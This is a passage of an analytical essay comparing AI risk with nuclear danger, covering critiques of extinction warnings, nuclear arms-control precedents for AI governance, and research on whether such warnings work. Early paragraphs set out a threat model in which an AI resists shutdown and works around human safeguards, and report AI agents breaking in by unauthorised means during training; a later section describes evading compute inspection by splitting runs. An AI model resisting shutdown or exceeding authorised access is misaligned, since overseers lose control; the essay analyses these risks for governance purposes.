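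The safeguards that have kept nuclear weapons unused since 1945 have all depended on people. Deterrence requires leaders who want to survive. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did no harm because officers checked them, and nothing was trying to stop the officers from checking. An AI system with any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it bore them no hostility, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. If it were also better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, it could work around each safeguard, and its makers might not get a second try. On this view, a statement that puts AI alongside nuclear war understates the danger, since governments at least know how to refrain from using nuclear weapons.

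The break-ins by OpenAI's agents support part of this argument, since the agents pursued a goal by means that nobody had authorised. But the company found out and paused its training. The break-ins do not show whether the argument is right that nobody could do roughly the same with a much more capable system.

The best argument against the comparison is the title of an October interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Very intelligent people are often powerless, and many people hold power without being especially intelligent. Power comes from money, legal authority, physical access and other people's cooperation, and a machine would have to obtain these from people and institutions that can refuse. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more of people's work to consist of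 controlling AI. A hostile system would then face many separate defences, some of them run with AI's help.

This is a strong argument against the idea that a machine could take over the world in a weekend, but it is weaker over a longer period because it depends on people continuing to withhold access. Companies and armed forces have good reasons to give AI systems more access every year, since a system that can act is more useful than one that only gives advice. AI systems can also gain access by hacking. The disagreement is therefore partly about what people will do. A country that kept AI agents out of its critical systems would have less to fear from the same machine than a country that let them in.

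AI can also be safer than a bomb because its behaviour depends on training. Developers can train an AI system to refuse a request for help making a pathogen, whereas a warhead explodes for anyone who can set it off. The system's refusals are unreliable, however, and fine-tuning can remove them.

### Self-interest and distraction

Some critics focus more on who gains from the nuclear comparison than on whether it is accurate. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. Elon Musk's record gives some grounds for suspicion. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that urged laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems. The letter had more than 30,000 signatories, according to TIME's *Max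 Tegmark*. Less than four months after signing it, Musk announced his own AI company.

A company may profit from saying that AI is dangerous and still be right. A possible profit motive is a better reason to examine the remedy that comes with a warning than to dismiss the warning. Licences that only the largest firms could afford would serve that motive, but a ban on superintelligence would not, because it would stop the richest companies first. The Future of Life Institute has collected more than 134,000 signatures for such a ban, which would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

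Hauser (2026) proposes another test in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*. He argues that people who really believed in a catastrophe would sacrifice some of their other political preferences to prevent it. This is a fair test of whether campaigners are sincere, but it doesn't show whether they are right about the danger.

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages the public to ignore data centres and AI in warfare while executives get rich. Sinha (2026) wrote *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* shortly after President Trump told the United Nations that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence", and that whoever won it would win. Sinha argues that such language misdirects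 public concern and derails policy, whether the speaker is promising utopia or warning of rogue machines.

The critics disagree about which dangers the public is neglecting. Geist said in 2015 that they were mainly nuclear weapons and the military uses of ordinary AI. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026), Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues say the neglected danger is the reckless expansion of computing in the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities in every area. They call claims of an imminent apocalypse spurious. All these critics assume that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another, and researchers have since tested this assumption in experiments.

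The dangers also overlap, because the military AI that Lennard wants people to notice is much the same as the military AI that the Board fears could help to start a nuclear war. The editors of the magazine Asterisk answered both charges in an issue on AI. They wrote that taking the threat seriously did not mean believing everything the heads of AI companies say, and that they worried about privacy, inequality and jobs as well as the end of life on Earth. The charge of distraction is strongest when applied to legislatures. An individual can worry about all of these dangers, but a legislature passes few laws on any subject, and a law that covers only future superintelligent systems does nothing for someone whom an existing system has harmed.

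### The AI Power Trip

The Bulletin's largest recent project on AI is about corporate power. The Bulletin's *The AI Power Trip* (2025) describes a year-long series, announced in October 2025, that would examine how the people and organisations developing AI are gaining control of governance, information, energy and the military-industrial complex, among other things. These subjects are very close to the ones Lennard thinks doomsaying hides.

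The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, including extinction, funded this reporting on the power that companies are acquiring now. The institute's grant record lists a recommended amount of $315,975, about 9 per cent of the Bulletin's revenue in the financial year that had just ended. In this case at least, concern about extinction increased attention to present harm.

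However, the institute was not a neutral sponsor. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and reporting that shows AI companies to be too powerful helps its cause. The grant record describes articles on how AI developers gain influence and power, which presupposes that they do. Ahmed suspects that warnings of extinction serve the companies, whereas the institute's funding could bias the reporting against them.

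The Bulletin named the institute as the sponsor when it announced the series, and its website lists a policy on editorial independence. Disclosure lets readers allow for a possible bias, but they can't tell from it whether the money affected the choice of stories. It would be better evidence of independence if the series examined the influence of wealthy AI safety campaigners, including its sponsor, as closely as that of the companies.

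## Nuclear arms control as a model for governing AI

Proposals for governing AI have borrowed international ownership, inspection, limits on spread and deterrence from nuclear policy, and one can draw on these ideas without believing that AI is as dangerous as the bomb. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, pairs its articles with precedents of this kind. It sensibly warns that a precedent shows only that governments can put a measure into practice, not that the measure will work. Whether the nuclear measures worked depended on facts about uranium, bombs and the states that had them, and some of those facts have no counterpart in AI.

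### International ownership

In March 1946 a group of consultants, with Oppenheimer as their leading physicist, finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the report's plan would have worked. The consultants assumed that inspection alone would not be enough, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run nuclear power stations, using uranium that the authority had made useless for weapons (the consultants wrongly believed this was possible). The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would have a great advantage.

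The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Williams (2005) quotes him telling the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". His plan would have left mining and refining to private companies, added swift punishment for violators and abolished the great powers' veto in atomic matters. He also wanted Soviet uranium surveyed first, while the United States would give up its bombs only later. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would start by destroying all atomic bombs within three months. They would keep the veto and punish violations under their own laws. The Bulletin printed both plans in its issue of 1 July.

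In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better negotiators would probably have failed too. Any gradual plan favours one side at each stage, and the two sides disagreed about how much. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, but it ended in August 1949.

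The order of concessions is a problem for AI too. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. All three favoured independent testing and a body led by the United States, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). One study that Hatz reviews concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could make this objection to an American-led body, whatever the companies intend.

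A proposal from late November is less open to this objection. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. Under a common limit, laboratories that are behind could catch up while the leader waited. This makes the limit fairer than Baruch's survey, but it also gives the leader a reason to delay agreeing to it.

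Ownership would be much harder to arrange than in 1946, when one government held all the bombs and there was no large nuclear industry to expropriate. Spreading the authority's data centres among countries would not help much, because a government that seized one might also get the files of the authority's best model, which it could copy to every computer it had. Seizing a uranium plant would have gained it only that plant. Still, the episode shows that a government can adopt a radical proposal as official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to a spectacular new technology and a sense that ordinary politics had failed. Hiroshima had shown what atomic bombs did, but there has been no comparable disaster with AI.

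### Inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Altman cited the agency as a precedent for regulating AI when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to it as a guide, according to AI Frontiers.

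The Bulletin promptly published a reply to Altman's company, *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023). Stewart agreed that the IAEA's safeguards give confidence that nobody is diverting nuclear material, but doubted that the same system would suit AI. According to Hatz, Stewart's reasons include that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private organisations do much of the development.

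Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit civil facilities to make sure that countries without nuclear weapons do not acquire them. They do not limit the American, Russian or Chinese arsenals. An AI agency that copied this model would therefore restrain almost every country except the United States and China, which lead in AI. To restrain those two, governments would need something closer to the treaties under which American and Russian inspectors checked each other's missiles. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

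### An enrichment plant and a data centre

The following example, which uses invented but realistic quantities, shows what inspectors could and could not learn. An enrichment plant takes in 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium in a year. About 0.711 per cent of it (7,110 kilograms) is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The operator declares that the plant has produced 108.47 tonnes of reactor fuel containing 4.5 per cent uranium-235, and 891.53 tonnes of waste containing 0.25 per cent.

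The inspectors weigh the cylinders, measure their radiation to check the enrichment and send samples to a laboratory. Uranium-235 does not vanish during enrichment, so they can calculate how much is missing ($M$), assuming that the stock inside the plant has not changed:

$$M = 7{,}110 - 4{,}881 - 2{,}229 = 0 \text{ kg}$$

The second figure is the uranium-235 in the fuel and the third is the uranium-235 in the waste. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, once highly enriched, as roughly enough for a bomb. That is 0.35 per cent of what this plant takes in, so the combined measurement errors have to be smaller than that. Inspectors also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few highly enriched particles can reveal that the plant has made material it should not have.

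These measurements cannot reveal a secret plant elsewhere or what the government intends to do next year. Producing reactor fuel also takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. A clean result therefore gives other countries some warning time but does not make them permanently safe.

Now suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. They run at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

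$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{26} \text{ operations}$$

Inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the maker's sales records and read the electricity meter. If the site has 100,000 chips and each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, it should use about 140 megawatts, and a much higher reading would suggest hidden chips. Inspectors could then estimate how much computing the site had done. If a treaty limited any one training run to 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's order made companies report their runs, this site could have done three times that much computing, enough to break the limit.

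Inspectors could not reliably tell from electricity use alone whether chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, because the same chips can do both. They would need the operator's records and software, or devices that log what each chip does. Companies would want to keep much of this information from competitors, and governments from foreign armed forces, so the inspectors would face the same resistance that Baruch's survey met.

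| | Enrichment plant | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| What counts towards the limit | Kilograms of uranium-235 | Operations in one training run |
| Sign of cheating | Missing material or highly enriched dust | More chips or electricity than declared |
| Effect of theft | Leaves a gap in the accounts | None, if the thief copies the model |
| Effect of better methods | The amount needed for a bomb hardly changes | The same computing produces a more capable model |
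| Way round the limit | A secret plant | A secret site, or a run split between sites |

The last row shows a serious weakness. If the company divided the run equally among four sites, each would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations and appear to comply. Inspectors would have to compare records from all four.

One study in Hatz's review argues that these problems could become as manageable as those of nuclear arms control if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. That seems plausible for counting hardware, and more so for verifying a complete halt to training at dedicated sites, because idle chips use far less electricity than busy ones. A limit on training is harder to check, because permitted work can hide forbidden work. Another AI Frontiers article proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies in the United States and China, without waiting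 for new monitoring technology. This would solve much of the technical problem, but both governments would have to accept the kind of access that Stalin refused.

### Limits on spread

In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, and many others soon afterwards as the cost fell. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union became tacit partners in preventing this. The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy and the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, all on McNamara's list, never built a bomb.

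The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked as well as it did partly because suppliers could restrict the materials for a bomb and the equipment for producing them. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. A few companies dominate their design and manufacture, and a single company makes the most advanced machines for producing them.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, writing for AI Frontiers, argue that this is not enough. They see non-proliferation as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get without them. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. They also point out that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas a slightly better AI model usually brings a slight advantage.

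Recent events support both sides. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy under licence because it was building its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Horowitz and Kahn predicted this substitution. But Bessent also thought China was probably many years behind, which would make the restrictions worthwhile if governments used the time well. He was defending his own government's policy, so his estimate calls for some caution.

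Controls on chips do little to restrict a model that a company has already trained. Such a model is stored as files, so encryption software is a closer precedent for controlling it than uranium. A RAND comparison of AI with four earlier technologies, including encryption, treats governing physical and non-physical assets as different problems. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s but largely gave up around the end of the decade, after the code had spread despite the restrictions.

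Horowitz and Kahn prefer the model of bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that everyone uses. This is good advice where countries want the same result, such as safe aircraft. Common standards would do much less to restrain a country that wanted a dangerous system for the advantage it might bring. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Their objection is therefore convincing for most present uses of AI but weakest for superintelligence, which is what worries the people who want a treaty.

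### Deterrence

If the leading countries will not accept inspectors, they might still restrain one another by threats. "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposes this and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. As Hatz explains, each power would know that rivals could attack its critical AI infrastructure, which might deter it from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making the United States more competitive.

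The proposal needs no treaty and very little trust, and it may simply describe what frightened governments would do anyway. But its timing makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can wait until after an attack to retaliate. A country that fears a rival's superintelligence has to act before the rival succeeds, because afterwards may be too late, so it has a reason to strike early.

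It would also have to judge how close the rival was. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but, as with the invented data centre, an outsider who sees chips and electricity does not know what they have produced, so a government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If the target belonged to a nuclear power, a strike meant to prevent a catastrophe might lead to nuclear war.

The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 are a closer precedent than the Cold War standoff, because Israel and the United States were trying to stop a programme before it produced a weapon. Seven months later, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that it was unclear whether the attacks had constrained Iran or persuaded it to seek nuclear weapons in secret. Sabotage could similarly drive AI development into hiding, and scattered or concealed data centres would be harder to attack and to inspect.

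### Human control of nuclear weapons

In January 2026 the Science and Security Board asked for talks between the United States, Russia and China on guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command and control. This was a much smaller request than any of the schemes above. The three countries would not have to agree on whether superintelligence is possible, or open their data centres to inspectors. Each also has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war by mistake, so leaders would mostly want to keep such an agreement anyway, and it would need less enforcement than a limit on training.

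The United States and China had already agreed on the central principle, and they made some further progress in late 2026.

| Date | Leaders | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | How either country would show that it complied |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi | A channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications | Rules for military AI |
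| 19 November 2026 | Trump, Xi and Putin | Nuclear war must never be fought, and the three will hold a dialogue on nuclear risks | A timetable and any arms-control talks |
| November 2026, announced on the 20th | Trump and Xi | Humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | What counts as involvement |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the September agreement, which followed a three-day summit in Washington. An incident channel could be useful if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's networks, because officials could explain what had happened before anyone treated the break-in as an attack. The channel does not restrict what either country builds.

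The three-power declaration from Shenzhen was weaker. Putin said that it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has somewhat more than 600 warheads and the other two countries have over 5,000 each. China has little reason to accept limits on warheads while that gap remains. But the gap matters much less for an agreement on human control, which would not require any country to give up a warhead.

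The last agreement in the table covers far more than the 2024 one, since most military decisions don't involve nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. AsiaOne quotes two versions from Bessent, who announced the agreement on television. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The second would leave many smaller decisions to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

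"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". The officers who nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error were fully involved. Two months before the Shenzhen meetings, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argued in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the principle of keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding one another to account.

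He proposes that the major nuclear powers make a formal, ideally binding commitment and hold technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation. Military officials would report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practices. He also wants countries to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which would give leaders more time to question a machine's output. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute funded, recommends similar precautions for systems close to nuclear weapons, including independent review, audit logs and tests of how people actually use the systems.

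Governments can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but they cannot verify human control of nuclear weapons that way, and no country is likely to let foreigners examine the software that runs its nuclear forces. Regular reports would depend partly on governments' honesty, but they would require each government to define what it means by control and would give the others specific claims to question.

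The leaders have done part of what the Board asked, because the United States and China are talking about military AI, but they have not produced the guidelines. Russia, the most important absentee, took no part in either the 2024 statement or the agreement Bessent described. According to Kimball, the Russian, American and Chinese armed forces are all racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control. The talks also do not mean that Washington wants broader rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the three-power summit, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

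## What is known about the effect of such warnings

The agreements on military AI in late 2026 gave the Science and Security Board part of what it had asked for in January. They do not show that its warning had any effect, because Biden and Xi had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons two years earlier, and the governments had their own reasons to talk. A warning can get attention, change beliefs, lead people to act, and change government policy, but each of these effects needs separate evidence because one can happen without the next.

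### Attention

In January 2018, the Board moved the Clock to two minutes to midnight. According to the Bulletin's *Annual Report 2017*, 2.2 million people watched the announcement on Facebook Live, more than 250,000 read the statement within a week, and nearly 7,500 news outlets carried the story. Rachel Bronson, who led the Bulletin at the time, told Esquire Singapore that the Clock had caught people's imagination because it was simple and blunt.

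These figures count contacts and don't measure what people took from them. A view on Facebook may last only a few seconds, and someone who follows the announcement every year was probably worried already. The annual report also reprints 14 headlines from around the world. Only two mention a danger, nuclear weapons in both cases, and most of the others just give the new time. Someone who saw only these headlines would not have learned what the Board wanted people to do.

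The figures also do not show how much attention the dangers would have received without the Clock. In 2025, a war rather than a setting of the Clock caused a surge in the Bulletin's readership. The Bulletin reported that the surge came during the two weeks of attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, and its most-read article of the year, with over 431,000 page views, was about the Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow.

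*The AI Tipping Point*, a TIME article (Perrigo, 2026), describes how Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic led to a surge of attention to AI safety that September. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, argues that Coxon's warning spread because safety researchers still working inside the companies backed it up. Tang borrowed the Clock for the title, so the image was useful even for a warning in which the Bulletin had no part.

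### Belief

In May 2017 the Museum of Science and Industry in Chicago opened an exhibition about the Clock, and independent evaluators interviewed visitors in early 2018. One answer was that the Clock existed "to keep a sense of urgency in people". Another was that its message was encouraging because it drew attention to the changes people have to make. The Bulletin printed a selection of answers but didn't say how many visitors were interviewed. The questions it printed were mostly about what visitors had understood and learned, and it is easier to inform people than to change their minds.

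The evidence about warnings of extinction from AI is much better. Critics often claim that these warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

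Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, divided the participants into groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about either immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

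The table gives the difference between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group. The p-value in brackets is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier result | Result in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
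| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 in Study 1 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 in Study 2 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 in Study 2 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously. The average rating rose by 0.25 on a five-point scale, as it would if a quarter of the participants moved up one point and the rest stayed where they were. Even this result was weaker on a ten-point scale, where the rise of 0.31 could easily be due to chance after the adjustment.

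Only one result supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would have less impact, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in the larger sample of Study 3, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check their earlier findings. This replication is useful, but one by another team would add more, because the same researchers ran both studies with participants from the same recruitment website. In every group of Study 3, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

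The experiments measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines, not after years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, adds that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Warnings about long-term risks may therefore distract legislatures or foundations even if they do not distract the public.

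The result also may not fully apply to the Doomsday Clock, because the headlines were about AI alone, whereas the Clock combines AI with nuclear war and climate change in one number. Researchers could easily test the Clock's effect directly by showing the announcement to a random half of a sample and asking everyone the same questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses a simpler design, surveying the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. The Bulletin could do the same with people who watch its announcement, though viewers who choose to watch may be unusually easy to persuade.

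### Action

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them. Most research on fear appeals concerns health topics, such as smoking or vaccination. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined the results of 127 articles with about 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so a typical person who received a fear appeal scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

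A frightening message is probably weak if it offers no remedy, but it need not be harmful. According to a theory by the communication researcher Kim Witte, people who feel threatened try to reduce the danger if they think they can. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. In 2000, Witte and Mike Allen combined earlier studies and found that strong fear appeals caused the most defensive reactions when they gave people little reason to think they could act. Tannenbaum's team also found that fear appeals worked better when they included a remedy, but identified no conditions in which they backfired.

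The Clock offers ordinary people few remedies. The Board addresses most of its requests to governments, and readers cannot carry out a request such as resuming arms talks with Russia themselves. At an event about the 2024 setting, Daniel Holz urged his audience to vote, according to The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. Voting is a real remedy, but a voter will hardly ever see a connection between one ballot and a treaty, whereas a smoker who quits can expect to benefit personally.

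The Clock's recent history makes this worse. A move away from midnight would be a sign that political pressure works, but the last one was in 2010, so people have had no such encouragement from the Clock for sixteen years. Heads of government are in a different position because they can do what the Board asks. For them, the research suggests pairing the alarm with a specific request, which the Board has done much better on nuclear weapons than on AI.

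Frightened people may also choose a remedy that the person warning them did not want. Rabinowitch concluded in 1951 that scientists had scared Americans into demanding more bombs. Under Witte's theory this was not avoidance, because people saw a danger and supported the response that seemed most likely to protect them.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Its survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 covered 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four random messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

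Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score partly by people's tendency to avoid reminders of death. Their survey did not test that explanation, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which fits poorly with it. They also say that people find it hard to relate to a danger with no precedent in their own lives, which seems a more likely explanation. They use it to explain the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, whose viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and in many cases remembered the Second World War. If they are right, the Board's nuclear warnings have an advantage over its warnings about AI.

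The survey has other limits. A message that ranks last among six themes may still motivate people to some extent. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own employment with political action. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand regulation, and their summary slightly overstates the result by calling existential risk the worst theme in all demographic groups, when it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. They wrote ten months before Coxon's warning, which was explicitly about extinction and spread widely.

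Some critics think the Clock's audience is getting tired of its warnings. PJ Media's *The Doomsday Clock and the Politics of Manufactured Panic* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, compares the Clock to a smoke alarm too close to the oven, whose owners eventually take out the batteries. The comparison assumes that the alarms were false, which nobody has shown. But people can also tire of true warnings, as did the reporter who felt numb after ten years of announcements. A steady fall in the audience would be better evidence of fatigue. The Bulletin's reports for 2017 and 2025 can't be used to measure a decline, because one counts readers in the first week and the other counts page views in the first month.

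### Policy

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy recommends thinking of a catastrophe as a certain destiny that people can still choose to avoid, because he believes this will make them act. Defilippi (2021), in *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*, calls the Clock a successful example of this "enlightened" doomsaying. He means that the Clock embodies Dupuy's attitude, and he argues this philosophically rather than measuring anyone's response. Success would also be hard to measure under Dupuy's approach, because if people heeded a warning and prevented a catastrophe, the world would look much as it would if the warning had never been needed.

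Political scientists use "securitise" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. A government that declares an epidemic a national emergency, for example, may be able to close borders without the usual debate. In *A Timely Prophet?* (2010), Juha Vuori treats the resets of the Clock as attempts to securitise the dangers or to reverse the process. Most such attempts are about the survival of a state, but the Clock is about the survival of humanity. Vuori observes that the scientists appealed to reason in their arguments and to people's feelings through the symbol.

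*Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) reviews the main theories of what it takes to get something accepted as a threat to survival. In the original version, speakers have to make the claim in the proper form and hold a position that allows them to make it. Later scholars put more weight on the audience, which may be the public or the officials whose approval the law requires. Acceptance does not guarantee protection, since a government can agree that something threatens survival and still respond badly. A government can also respond well without ever using such language.

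The Board's statements fit the form, since they name a threat to civilisation, stress that time is short and propose a way out. But the Board's position is much weaker than a president's. A president who declares an emergency changes what officials are allowed to do. The Board's announcement can have that effect only if somebody with authority takes up the claim.

Vuori doubted that images alone could turn an issue into a security matter if institutions had not already treated it as one. Nuclear weapons met that condition long before 1947. AI meets it in part, since the major powers already discuss its military uses, but governments have done much less about loss of control. If Vuori is right, a picture of a clock can strengthen the case for treating military AI as a security matter but is unlikely to establish that case for superintelligence.

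Governments may also securitise AI in a way the Board opposes. The Swiss business school IMD (2026) describes how the Trump administration presented deregulation of AI as essential to national security, and how the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first warfighting force". This framing treats the United States as what needs protecting and faster AI development as the exceptional measure. Campaigners who convince a government that AI is a matter of survival cannot control which measures it takes.

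Evidence that the warnings influenced AI policy would have to show what officials did and why, such as a law whose sponsors gave the Clock as a reason or a negotiator's account of using the Board's requests. A mention in a speech is weaker evidence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the Clock's new setting of 90 seconds to midnight when he presented his priorities for 2023. This shows that senior officials are aware of the Clock, but the speech was mainly about subjects such as war, poverty and the climate.

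The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reaches the AI debate most visibly through campaigners. Before the 2026 announcement, it gave advocacy organisations publicity material and ideas for using the Clock. It judged that this had led to social media posts, email campaigns and opinion articles from groups including the Future of Life Institute. The institute sent its more than 70,000 subscribers a newsletter headed *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026). Such publicity attracts attention, but it has influence only if a politician responds to it.

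Comparing the Clock with policy over the years cannot settle whether the warnings influence policy. The Clock tends to be further from midnight when policy is good, but mainly because the Board sets it in response to policy. In 1991, for example, the Board moved the hand back after the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a major arms treaty.

The timing of events suggests more strongly that the warnings from inside the AI companies had an effect. Coxon resigned in early September 2026. On 12 September, Tang reports, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators permanently on site, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon did the same. Public pressure may well have hurried them, although companies can also prepare such steps for months. Both commitments were voluntary, and Tang argues that AI also needs international cooperation.

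### The AI Safety Clock

In September 2024 IMD started the AI Safety Clock, and acknowledged the Doomsday Clock as its inspiration (IMD, 2024). Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning a very capable system that acts without human control, could do humanity significant harm.

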